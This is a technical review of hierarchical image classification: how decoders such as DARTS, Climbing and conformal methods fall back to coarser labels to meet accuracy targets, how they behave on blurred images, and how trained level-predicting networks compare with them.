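DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), a 2012 method from Deng and colleagues, searches for the decoder that gives the most correct information while keeping accuracy at or above a floor the user sets. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, including general ones. The root label is correct for every image, so some decoder always meets the floor.

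DARTS picks the node with the highest (I(n) + λ)p(n), where λ is the flat bonus for being correct. If the probabilities are right, raising λ never lowers the decoder's average accuracy and never raises the average information it gives. A binary search can therefore find the right λ:

1. Decode the labelled photographs with λ = 0, and stop if the accuracy already meets the floor.
2. Otherwise, try the λ halfway between 0 and an upper limit.
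3. If the accuracy is too low, search the upper half of the range. If it is higher than necessary, search the lower half.
4. Repeat until the accuracy is at the floor or just above it.

For an accuracy floor of 1 − ε, the upper limit on λ is I(leaf) × (1 − ε)/ε. The root would score λ on every photograph, so the chosen labels must score at least λ on average. If the share of correct labels is a, their average score is at most (I(leaf) + λ)a. So a is at least λ/(I(leaf) + λ), which equals 1 − ε when λ is at its upper limit. In the eight-leaf tree, with a floor of 90%, the limit is 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27.

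If the search finds a decoder whose accuracy exactly equals the floor, no other decoder with that accuracy gives more information. The search may not find one if accuracy jumps as λ rises. Suppose every photograph had the same probabilities as the original eight-leaf example. Accuracy would jump from 0.86 to 1 when the label changed from "animal" to the root, so with a floor of 0.9 the search would choose the root for every photograph. Answering "animal" for 70% of them and the root for the rest would also meet the floor and give some information. Deng and colleagues prove that no such jump occurs if the probabilities, except those equal to 0 or 1, vary smoothly from photograph to photograph.

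The proof that DARTS is optimal assumes true probabilities, but meeting the accuracy floor doesn't require them, because DARTS measures accuracy on labelled validation photographs. To allow for chance, Deng and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy and adjusted DARTS so that the interval's lower end met the floor.

The classifiers were weak by modern standards. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, argmax decoding was right for 41.5% of photographs. DARTS with λ = 0 was right for 70.5%, and it gave slightly more correct information (42.3% of the maximum, against 41.5%). With an accuracy floor of 90%, DARTS gave a leaf label for 28% of photographs, a general label for 55% and the root for 17%. With 7,404 leaves, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%. So a classifier that usually got the exact class wrong could still be right 90% of the time and give useful labels to most photographs.

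### Curves instead of single settings

Comparing classifiers at a single threshold can mislead, because which one is better may depend on the threshold. Valmadre therefore compares them over a range of thresholds. The decoder returns the most informative node whose probability is above a threshold τ, which gives majority decoding when τ is one half. Raising τ makes the labels correct more often but less specific, and plotting correctness against specificity gives an operating curve.

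In the eight-leaf example, the label is "golden retriever" for τ below 0.40, "dog" from 0.40 to 0.70, "animal" from 0.70 to 0.86, and the root above that. Valmadre's algorithm finds these switching points for each photograph, merges them into one sorted list, and updates the total score at each point, so it doesn't have to try every value of τ.

One of his measures of specificity is information recall, the share of the true leaf's information that the label gets right. For a photograph of a Labrador, "dog" and "golden retriever" both score two thirds. These are the average recalls on 10,000 species when the threshold makes 90% or 95% of labels correct:

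| Classifier | Recall at 90% correct | Recall at 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat softmax, with leaf probabilities summed | 52.4% | 45.9% |
| Top-down, one softmax per group of siblings | 42.0% | 35.7% |
| Top-down, a yes-or-no score per node | 40.5% | 34.3% |

The flat softmax gave more information at 95% correct than either top-down classifier did at 90%. It beat them across nearly the whole curve, and also beat the top-down softmax across the range on ImageNet. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn broad classes better from narrow labels. At the third of the taxonomy's seven levels, a network trained on species was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained directly on that level.

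The order reversed when Valmadre removed half of the species from training and tested on those species. Average precision over the curve was then 51.6% for the top-down softmax and 49.5% for the flat softmax. The gap is small, but a method that does better on species it was trained on can do worse on new ones.

### Climbing from the most probable leaf

Goren and colleagues treat falling back to a general label as a partial refusal to answer. Their approach, hierarchical selective classification, uses two measures, risk and coverage. Risk is the share of labels that are wrong. Coverage is the average information of the labels as a fraction of a leaf's information. In the eight-leaf tree, a leaf has coverage 1, "dog" 2/3, "animal" 1/3 and the root 0. If the tree had only leaves and a root, coverage would be the share of photographs that the system answers.

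Goren and colleagues' main decoder, Climbing, resembles the earlier method by Davis and co-workers. After temperature scaling, it moves up from the most probable leaf to the first node whose probability is at least a threshold θ. In their example, a ViT-L/16 network that always gives a leaf label has a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.13. Setting θ to 0.77 lowers coverage to 0.8 and risk to 0.04, which means the labels carry a fifth less information and the errors fall by more than two thirds.

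The obvious alternative is Valmadre's rule, which picks the most informative node above the threshold wherever it is in the tree. The two rules usually agree at high thresholds, but they can part ways when the most probable leaf is in a minority branch. In the earlier example with one guitar at 0.30 and seven animals at 0.10 each, they give:

| Threshold | Climbing | Most informative node |
|---|---|---|
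| 0.25 | guitar | guitar |
| 0.50 | root | animal |
| 0.80 | root | root |

If the photograph does show a guitar, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 makes Valmadre's rule replace a correct label with a wrong one. This can't happen with Climbing, because all its possible labels for a photograph lie on one path from a leaf to the root, and every node above a correct node is also correct. Valmadre's rule has this property only for thresholds of 0.50 or more, where the nodes that qualify form a single path. The drawback of Climbing is that it sometimes ends at the root when a more specific label would be correct.

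Goren and colleagues compared the rules on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, using the area under the curve of risk against coverage. Lower is better, and these are averages multiplied by 1,000:

| Rule | Without temperature scaling | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf label or root, nothing between | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Most informative node above the threshold | 40.0 | 37.2 |
| Climbing | 39.2 | 36.5 |

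General labels clearly help. Climbing's lead over the other hierarchical rule is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests, because that comparison applies temperature scaling only to Climbing (36.5 against 40.0). With scaling for both, the gap shrinks from 3.5 to 0.7. Climbing is still slightly ahead, perhaps because networks learn to pick leaves and Climbing makes use of that by starting from the best leaf.

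The benefit of general labels also depends on how one counts mistakes. When Goren and colleagues penalised a wrong breed less than a wrong kind of animal, Climbing's improvement over the leaf-or-root rule dropped from 15% to 5%. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of rule. Classifiers built on CLIP's features, with a final layer trained on ImageNet, improved the area by more than 40% over classifiers of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

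### Finding the threshold for a target accuracy

Because Climbing never makes a correct label wrong, every labelled photograph has a lowest threshold that makes its label correct. If the argmax leaf is right, that threshold is zero. If the photograph shows a Labrador and the eight-leaf classifier favours "golden retriever" at 0.40, any threshold just above 0.40 moves the label up to "dog".

Goren and colleagues compute this number for each of n calibration photographs and sort the results from lowest to highest. For a target accuracy of 1 − α, they take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 photographs and a target of 90%, that is the 90th. The number for a new photograph from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so the photograph's label is correct about 90% of the time.

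Accuracy varies by chance from one calibration set to another. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration photographs, α is the target error rate, and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 95%, accuracy is within about 0.5 percentage points of the target for nine out of ten calibration sets of 5,000 photographs. With 500 photographs, the margin is about 1.6 points. Users can also use the formula to calculate how many photographs they need for a given margin and confidence level.

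Goren and colleagues ran this algorithm and DARTS on the same 1,115 classifiers, drawing 5,000 calibration photographs 1,000 times for each:

| Target accuracy | DARTS, error in points | Climbing, error in points | DARTS, coverage | Climbing, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

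The errors of 0.02 are presumably what remains after averaging over the runs, since the Beta formula implies that a single run typically misses a 95% target by about 0.25 points. DARTS's larger misses may be partly by design, if it sets the lower end of a confidence interval at the floor. The difference in coverage at 99% is more meaningful, because Climbing keeps almost twice as much information as DARTS. With one ResNet-152 and a target of 95%, DARTS assigned the root label to every photograph.

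Neither method can hit a target below the accuracy of the leaf labels. At a target of 70%, Climbing missed by 10.8 points on average, because many of the networks were already more accurate than that without any general labels. The extra accuracy isn't a practical problem, but it is an exception to the two-sided guarantee. The proof assumes that no two photographs have the same lowest threshold, and in practice the lowest threshold is zero for every photograph with a correct leaf label.

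### Conformal prediction on a tree

The sorting trick comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a list of classes and guarantee how often the list contains the true one. In the simplest version, the user records the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of each photograph in a labelled calibration set. If 90% of these probabilities are at least 0.12, the method lists every class with a probability of at least 0.12. On new photographs from the same source, the list then contains the true class at least 90% of the time, with a tiny correction for the size of the calibration set. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, but a bad classifier produces longer lists.

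Conformal papers call this rate "coverage", which is unrelated to Goren and colleagues' coverage. "Hit rate" is a clearer name. The rate is an average over photographs, so it is a poor guide to any single photograph or class.

Mortier and colleagues adapted the idea to trees. Their one-node method climbs from the argmax leaf, much as Goren and colleagues' does, but it chooses at random between the last two nodes of the climb. Without the random choice, the steps up the tree are so big that the method overshoots its target hit rate. On photographs of 1,000 plant species, the version without randomness gave answers that covered 999 species on average, and its hit rate was 100% against a target of 90%. But with randomness, the same photograph can get "dog" on one run and "animal" on the next.

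With randomness, all the methods below had hit rates of about 90%. The last three columns give the average number of leaves that an answer covers:

| Dataset | Classes | Top leaf right | Any list of leaves | Up to three nodes | One node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 97 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 76% | 1.9 | 20 | 45 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 | 1,000 | 42% | 26 | 390 | 521 |

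An average below 1 means some lists are empty. Restricting the answer to one node adds few extra species when the classifier is accurate and very many when it isn't. For the plants, a list of 26 scattered species is enough to reach 90%, but the one-node answers cover half of the flora. Part of the problem is that the tree has only family, genus and species levels, and species that look alike often belong to different families.

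den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let an answer mix general and specific nodes. They look for the answer with the lowest cost,

cost = number of nodes + β × number of leaves covered

among answers that keep the guaranteed hit rate. For ImageNet, their method prepares one candidate answer at each level of the hierarchy and returns the cheapest. Choosing the cheapest candidate afterwards can break the guarantee, because an answer may be cheap precisely because it leaves out the true class. The method therefore uses a threshold strict enough for all of the candidates to contain the true class at once. A node is at least as probable as any leaf under it, so the threshold for leaves is already strict enough. When the researchers skipped this precaution, the hit rate fell to 93.2%, below the target of 98%.

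These are the results for a ResNet-152 on undamaged ImageNet photographs, with that target:

| Method | Hit rate | Nodes per answer | Leaves covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of leaves | 98.1% | 11.0 | 11 |
| Lowest common ancestor of that list | 98.1% | 1.0 | 345 |
| Conformal Structured Prediction, an earlier method | 98.5% | 5.0 | 270 |
| Mixed levels | 98.8% | 3.7 | 86 |

Mixed answers are shorter than lists of leaves but cover about eight times as many leaves. On ImageNet, den Hengst and colleagues report a significant preference for mixed answers, in 71% of cases, but they judged the answers themselves and could tell which method was theirs.

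### A fixed threshold on blurrier images

Every guarantee above assumes that the calibration photographs and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. Sharp calibration photographs and blurred new ones are not exchangeable.

A fixed threshold does adapt to blur to some extent. As the probabilities spread out, Climbing has to go higher to reach the same θ. These are its labels for the invented golden retriever at four levels of blur, taking the probabilities as they are:

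| Threshold | Level 0 (clear) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (blurriest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | golden retriever | dog | dog | animal |
| 0.70 | golden retriever | dog | animal | animal |
| 0.90 | dog | root | root | root |

At levels 2 and 3 the climb starts from a wrong leaf ("Labrador", then "tabby") and still ends at a correct label.

A decoder's error rate can rise as images get worse even when the classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the decoder gives only labels with a probability of at least 0.75. On clear photographs, 90% of the labels it gives have a probability of 0.99 and the other 10% have 0.78, so 96.9% are correct. On blurred photographs, only 30% have 0.99 and 70% have 0.78, so 84.3% are correct. The error rate is about five times as high on the blurred photographs. Perfect calibration guarantees only that each label's chance of being right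 is at least the threshold. The error rate is lower on clear photographs because more of the labels are far above it.

If the network also becomes overconfident, accuracy can drop below θ too. The class lists from *Predicted Class Correction*, with thresholds set on clean photographs, give an idea of how bad this can get on ImageNet-C. Their target was a hit rate of 90%. The last column is a rough calculation of what would happen if a decoder answered with the root, which is always correct, whenever the list was empty:

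| Damage | Level | Hit rate | Empty lists | Hit rate with the root for empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out of focus | 3 | 50% | 27% | 77% |
| out of focus | 5 | 23% | 50% | 73% |
| motion blur | 3 | 51% | 24% | 75% |
| motion blur | 5 | 22% | 43% | 65% |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 77% | 9% | 86% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 52% | 18% | 71% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 10% | 55% | 64% |

Many of the failures are refusals (empty lists), which a hierarchy would turn into harmless but useless labels. Even without those failures, the decoder would miss its target error rate, since more than half of the non-empty lists were wrong at the heaviest out-of-focus blur.

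Lists built differently hold up better. A method called adaptive prediction sets adds classes in order of probability until their total passes a threshold, so its lists grow when the probabilities spread out. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated it on clear photographs of 196 car models and tested it on blurred ones, again with a target of 90%. These are the results for CLIP:

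| Blur level | Top leaf right | Hit rate | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 62% | 91% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 49% | 91% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 42% | 90% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 31% | 86% | 24.8 |

CLIP held its hit rate well by giving longer and longer lists. Climbing also adds up probability until the total is high enough, so it should behave more like this than like the lists that went empty. The result depends on the network. OpenCLIP and SigLIP, two more accurate relatives of CLIP, did worse at the heaviest blur. Both of their hit rates fell to 79%, with lists averaging 7 and 11 car models respectively. CLIP's hit rate also varied by car model, and at the same blur level it was only 17% for the worst one.

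Better calibration alone is unlikely to keep the error rate steady as images get worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that answer only when confident on small, increasingly damaged photographs, and found that they became confidently wrong. Temperature scaling improved their calibration error but not their choice of which photographs to label. Averaging several networks improved both.

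### Calibrating for each level of blur

The direct remedy is to blur the labelled photographs too and find a separate threshold for each blur level. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, notes that choosing a setting separately for each subset of the data gives a guarantee for each subset, but that the guarantee is uninformative if the subset is small. For Climbing with a target of 95%, 5,000 photographs give a margin of about 0.5 points. The margin grows to about 1.1 points per level if the photographs are split among five blur levels, and to about 4 points, nearly as large as the permitted error rate, if they are split among all 75 combinations of damage and severity in ImageNet-C. Artificial blur reduces this problem because each labelled photograph can be blurred to every level.

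As with separate temperatures, the system needs to estimate how blurred a photograph is. It could compute a sharpness score and calibrate separately for each range of scores. The guarantee would then hold within each range, as long as new photographs in that range resemble the calibration ones. They may not if the calibration photographs were given artificial Gaussian blur and the new ones are blurred by camera shake.

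Another approach gives more weight to the calibration photographs that most resemble the new ones. This restores the guarantee if only the mix of images has changed and the weights are right. It can't help much when all the calibration photographs are sharp, because there are no blurred ones to give more weight to.

A more cautious option is to find a threshold for every group and use the strictest one everywhere. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested this on signals rather than photographs. With one method and an error limit of 10%, using the strictest threshold largely restored the guarantee, but the share of inputs the system answered fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had only 200 calibration examples, and the threshold for all of them came from the hardest group. In a hierarchy, the equivalent decoder would answer with the root almost every time.

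Calibrating on one difficult set is a milder version of the same idea. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP on ordinary photographs and tested it on sketches, the hit rate was 86% instead of 90%. When they calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs, it was 93%. A threshold set on the blurriest photographs a system is likely to receive might similarly be stricter than necessary for clearer ones, which would make their labels vaguer. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.90 changes the clear photograph's label from "golden retriever" to "dog" and gives the other photographs only the root label.

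All of this needs labelled photographs of the right quality. Without them, a system can use the classifier's own guesses on the damaged images as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a cautious form of this on small images with increasing noise. The method missed the target less often than a threshold from clean images, but its lists were longer, especially under heavy noise. Lists were also long in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026), which adapts calibration from clean images to damaged ones. They averaged roughly 30 to 60 of the 100 classes in one collection of damaged photographs.

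## How well do classifiers trained to fall back to coarser labels work?

Classifiers trained to choose their own label level beat other trained hierarchical networks on damaged images, but the published tests don't show that they beat an ordinary classifier with a good decoder. A fair test would train an ordinary classifier on the same damaged images and let a decoder choose the level. Without that baseline, a gain might come from a stronger network or from training on damaged images, rather than from learning when to fall back. In the 2016 blur study, for example, a little extra training on out-of-focus images recovered most of the accuracy that VGG-16 had lost to that blur, without a label hierarchy.

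### A network that predicts the level

In *Semantic Guided Level-Category Hybrid Prediction Network for Hierarchical Image Classification*, Wang, Chen and Qian (2022) trained a network to predict both a class and a level in the label hierarchy. They assume that each image's quality determines the right level for its label, such as species for a sharp photograph of a bird and family for a poor one.

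The researchers built two datasets to train and test the classifier. One starts from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, grouped into 38 families and 13 orders. The other starts from satellite images of 21 types of ship in three broad groups. The researchers damaged each image with noise, motion blur, lower resolution, blacked-out patches or several of these at once, at random strengths. Image quality therefore varies a lot, but the datasets don't include copies of the same image at increasing levels of damage.

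The researchers then used an existing hierarchical classifier to set the level of each damaged image. If the classifier got a bird's order and family right but its species wrong, they set the image's level to "family". If it got even the order wrong, or gave contradictory answers, they damaged the original again with new random settings. The final bird test set has 2,847 images at species level, 1,052 at family level and 1,895 at order level.

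These levels record where one classifier failed, not how much an image shows. That classifier had also trained on the clean originals of the test images, which may have helped it recognise the damaged copies. The researchers replaced every image whose order it got wrong, so the right answer is never the root.

The network has three parts. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, extracts features. A second module scores every class by comparing these features with word vectors for the class names. Word vectors are lists of numbers, learned from text, that represent words' meanings. A final layer predicts the level from all the class scores.

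That final layer is in effect a decoding rule. Like majority decoding, it uses class scores to choose a level, but its thresholds are learned in training. One could presumably fit such a layer to the scores of an already trained classifier, which would take much less computation than training a new network.

Wang and colleagues trained all three parts together. The network learned about orders, but not families or species, from images marked "order". Half of the bird training images (3,014 of 5,994) lost their species labels in this way, although the original dataset supplies those labels and an ordinary classifier could have trained on all of them.

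For comparison, the researchers added a trained level predictor to each of four earlier hierarchical networks. No network in the comparison used a post-hoc decoder, which is applied after training.

| Network | Birds, tree distance | Birds, precision | Birds, recall | Ships, tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four earlier networks | 0.81 | 85.4% | 84.4% | 0.38 |
| New network, plain transformer | 0.56 | 90.5% | 91.8% | |
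| New network, with word vectors | 0.52 | 90.7% | 92.8% | 0.35 |

On birds, the plain transformer shortened the tree distance by 0.25 steps, and adding the word vectors shortened it by another 0.04. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a transformer.

The scoring also penalises a network for recognising more than the labelling classifier did, because it measures tree distance from the assigned level rather than from the true leaf. Suppose the labelling classifier assigned a blurred golden retriever to the level of "dog". The answer "dog" then gets no penalty, while "golden retriever" is penalised one step, the same as "Labrador" or "animal". Majority decoding would be at a disadvantage under this scoring unless someone refitted its threshold to the assigned levels.

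### How HierUQ chooses a level

*HierUQ* (2026), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, builds on the same ingredients. It combines a vision transformer's features with word vectors for the class names, and then passes information between parent and child classes. The rest of the system works roughly as follows:

1. **Class probabilities.** The network predicts probabilities separately at each level, such as order, family and species. Training penalises it when a class's probability differs from the sum of its children's probabilities. (With a summed softmax the two always match.)
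2. **Confidence and uncertainty.** A small subnetwork at each level turns the features into a confidence between 0 and 1. The system runs the subnetwork several times with random parts switched off. If the results vary a lot, the uncertainty is high.
3. **Calibration.** The system corrects each confidence using held-out images, and fits a separate temperature to the class probabilities at each level.
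4. **Fallback.** A policy, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), decides whether to move to a coarser level.

The correction in step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule:

corrected confidence = c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

Here c is the raw confidence, a is how common such a confidence is among correct predictions, and b is how common it is among wrong ones. If c is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the corrected confidence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.12) = 0.33.

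According to Paper Notes' machine-made summary of *HierUQ*, the fallback policy can stay at the current level, move up or stop. Its inputs are the image's features, the confidence, the uncertainty and the current level. The reward combines accuracy, efficiency, specificity and consistency between levels.

The supplement to *HierUQ* also describes choosing a level by comparing accuracy, uncertainty, specificity and cost, and discarding any level that another beats overall. More than one level will often remain, since a finer label is more specific but usually less accurate. The supplement doesn't explain how this choice relates to the learned policy.

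Classifiers may not need special training to fall back to coarser labels. In one example from Paper Notes, a classifier gives a damaged photograph of a bird the wrong species label with 28% confidence, but assigns 76% to the cormorant family. Majority decoding would also reject the species and return the family, using only those two probabilities. The extra training is worthwhile only if it makes the probabilities more accurate or chooses better label levels than a threshold does.

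### HierUQ on ships and birds

*HierUQ* uses test images of ships and birds from the same two sources, with the same four kinds of damage applied at random strengths. A pretrained classifier again set the levels, and the researchers reviewed its labels for the ships. The bird dataset has the same number of images at each level as the 2022 one, in both the training and test sets. Random damage is unlikely to produce the same counts twice, so this is probably the same dataset under a new name.

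Paper Notes gives these results. "Path score" is an inverse version of tree distance, so higher is better:

| Network | Ships, path score | Ships, fine accuracy | Birds, species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, a standard transformer | 66.0 | 85.0% | 61.6% |
| BiLT | 68.7 | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| VT-BPAN | 71.1 | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| TransHP | 71.9 | 88.6% | 76.8% |
| The 2022 network | 72.7 | 88.9% | 79.5% |
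| HierUQ, simpler feature fusion | 76.3 | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| HierUQ, full system | 85.5 | 92.2% | 85.7% |

The full system beats the best earlier network by 12.7 points on the ships' path score, by 3.4 points on fine ship types and by 2.8 points on bird species. The table leaves out the path scores for birds because they are suspect. Paper Notes lists 99.59 for the full system but marks it as a possible reading error, and its figure for the 2022 network, 90.71, is the same as the hierarchical precision that Wang and colleagues reported.

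The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on ships. Adding only the fallback to a basic version raised the path score by 8.6 points, from 58.6 to 67.3. Replacing the simpler fusion of image features and word vectors with the full one raised it by 9.2 points, from 76.3 to 85.5. Better fusion therefore helped at least as much as fallback, though the two gains started from different versions of the system.

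Fallback alone also raised fine accuracy from 77.7% to 85.2%, which is surprising because fallback is meant to make labels coarser. Training the policy may have improved the features, or the fine accuracy may cover only images that received a fine label, in which case part of the gain would come from skipping hard images.

The full system's level accuracy on ships, apparently the share of images assigned to the right level, was 78.5%. Always choosing the finest level would score 63% if the ship set has the same mix of levels as the 2022 test set. The system has learned something about when to fall back, but a plain threshold might have achieved much of the same improvement. None of the networks in the table is described as using a post-hoc decoder, so the results don't show whether it would.

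### Training when some labels are coarse

In some training sets, some images have only coarse labels, because the annotator could not tell the species or the image did not show it. A distant bird might be labelled only "bird", and a close-up "bald eagle". Park, Wang and Yu (*Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, CVPR 2026) study how to train on such a mixture.

Labelling images by hand at the right level is expensive. The satellite collection *LEVIRDet*, with 2.56 million labelled objects, took more than 10,000 person-hours of annotation and checking. Park and colleagues instead started from fully labelled datasets and removed labels. For ImageNet, they first simplified WordNet's hierarchy to three levels, with 20 basic classes (such as dog), 127 intermediate ones and 505 fine ones. They then asked CLIP to classify each training image at the two finer levels:

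- The basic label always stayed.
- The intermediate label stayed if CLIP got it right.
- The fine label stayed if CLIP got both of the finer levels right.

They also removed some further intermediate labels to make the task harder. In the end, 32.6% of the images kept all three labels, 28.0% kept two and 39.4% kept only the basic one. For birds and other wildlife, they replaced CLIP with BioCLIP, a similar model trained on living things.

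The missing labels did a lot of harm. These are the results for H-CAST, an existing hierarchical network, trained with full labels and then with mixed ones. A prediction counts as right only if it is right at every level:

| Dataset | Training images that kept a fine label | Accuracy, full labels | Accuracy, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 31.5% | 84.9% | 45.1% |
| iNaturalist (10,000 species) | 22.5% | 64.9% | 25.6% |
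| ImageNet (505 fine classes) | 32.6% | 76.5% | 57.6% |

Replacing known species labels with coarser ones on blurred training images may make a network much worse at recognising species. The drop measured here may not be the same size in other cases, because these networks lost more than two thirds of their fine labels, mostly on images that were hard for CLIP.

Park and colleagues recovered part of the loss in two ways. In the first, a language model that can read images describes each training picture ("short legs", "pointed ears"), and the classifier is trained to match its features to the description. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 57.6% to 63.2%. The second method fills in missing labels with the classifier's own guesses and groups images whose guesses agree at every level. It worked better on iNaturalist, reaching 31.7%, compared with 25.6% for H-CAST alone and 29.7% for H-CAST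 with descriptions. Descriptions probably help less there because so many species look alike.

The experiment is about learning from incomplete labels, though the test images kept all of theirs. It didn't vary image quality in steps, so it doesn't show how a network's answers change as one image gets worse.

### Two stopping rules on the same network

The same paper does compare two decoders on one trained network, which is closer to the missing baseline. Both start at the basic level and move to finer labels. The confidence rule stops when the next label's probability is below 0.9. The consistency rule has no threshold and stops only when a finer label contradicts the coarser one above it. For one photograph, a network's successive labels were "dog", "hound dog" and "megalith", so the consistency rule would return "hound dog".

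These are the shares of all ImageNet test images that received a correct label at each level, using H-CAST trained with descriptions:

| Level | Confidence rule | Consistency rule |
|---|---|---|
| basic | 89% | 94% |
| intermediate | 73% | 84% |
| fine | 48% | 63% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the consistency rule is more reliable. It gives more correct fine labels, but it also stops at a coarser label less often. The network's answers contradicted each other on 18.6% of the images, so the rule gave the other 81.4% a fine label. Only 63.2% of all images were labelled correctly at every level, so about 22% of the fine labels were wrong. A threshold of 0.9 should allow fewer errors than that if the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

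The choice of threshold also favours the consistency rule. The researchers picked 0.9 from a range of 0.85 to 0.99 and didn't test values near 0.5, the threshold for majority decoding. With a lower threshold, the classifier would have stopped at a coarse label less often and given more correct fine labels.

On blurred images the consistency rule could be risky, because low confidence alone never makes it stop. Applied to the invented golden retriever from earlier, with the most probable class taken at each level, it gives:

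| Blur | Most probable class at each level | Consistency rule | Majority decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | animal, dog, golden retriever | golden retriever | golden retriever |
| Level 1 | animal, dog, golden retriever | golden retriever | dog |
| Level 2 | animal, dog, Labrador | Labrador (wrong) | dog |
| Level 3 | animal, dog, tabby | dog | animal |

At level 2, the rule names the wrong breed with a probability of 0.27, because "Labrador" is consistent with "dog" even when the breed is wrong. Networks that predict each level separately, as these do, may produce inconsistent labels more often on poor images, which would make the rule fall back to coarser labels more often. Nobody has measured this on graded blur.

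### Insects in a camera trap

Field cameras produce naturally degraded images. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for insects that crawl or fly through a small filming device attached to a net. The dataset contains about a million cropped images from 1,801 videos recorded on grassland in northern Germany. Many of the crops are tiny, and the most common size in one of the two years was 90 by 90 pixels. The labels form a hierarchy of 34 classes on five levels, from "insect" or "arachnid" down to groups such as hoverflies.

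The network gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. The decoder finds the path through the tree with the highest total score. It then starts at the deepest class on that path and moves up until it reaches one with a probability above 0.6. If none passes, it returns the top-level class. This is a post-hoc threshold rule much like Climbing, applied to a network trained on the hierarchy.

In the results, coverage is the share of images with a known label at a level for which the system also gave a label at that level. Accuracy is the share of those labels that were right:

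| Level | Test images | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 76,384 | 100% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 73,805 | 93.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 66,046 | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 42,676 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| 5 (most specific) | 38,377 | 92.5% | 82.3% |

The 98.8% accuracy at level 1 is slightly below the 98.9% that a system would score by answering "insect" every time, since only 829 of the test images show arachnids. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with depth, partly because each level covers a different set of images; some insects, for example, have no label below level 2.

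The threshold removed only 0.5% of the images at the deepest level, in addition to the 7.0% whose best path was already too short. At level 2 it removed 5.9%. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 reduced coverage at levels 2 to 5 from 93–98% to 77–89% and increased accuracy from 80–87% to 85–92%.

Whether a coarser label would correct a wrong one depends heavily on the insect. When the system misclassified fruit flies of the family Tephritidae, it always chose a class with the same parent, so moving up one level would have corrected every mistake. For wasps of the family Vespidae, moving up one level would have corrected only 2% of mistakes. The system labeled 9% of these wasps as hoverflies, which look like wasps but are flies, and the two share no class below "insect" in this tree.

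Mahfoud and colleagues found that the total number of pixels available for a class explained 45% of the variation in how well the system recognised it, compared with 35% for the number of images alone. Low resolution therefore seems to matter, but this result compares different insects, and the study did not vary the quality of images of the same insect in steps. The test images are also not all independent, because a single video can supply thousands of them, and all those of one family of flies show the same individual.

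The researchers write that their model improves on non-hierarchical classifiers, but they don't report results for any. They could easily have added an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, with its probabilities summed and the same 0.6 threshold.

### Adding confidence to a finished model

A language model that names an organism in words doesn't give a probability for each class, so none of these decoders can use its answer directly. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate estimator to predict whether the model's answer is right at each taxonomic rank.

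Each method's score is how often it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. A simple baseline that used the probability of the answer's words scored 0.57, and the trained estimators scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A system could use such estimates to end an answer at the most specific rank whose estimated confidence is high enough, such as family instead of species. The estimator judges an answer the model has already given, so these scores don't show whether models choose broader names on their own when an image is unclear.
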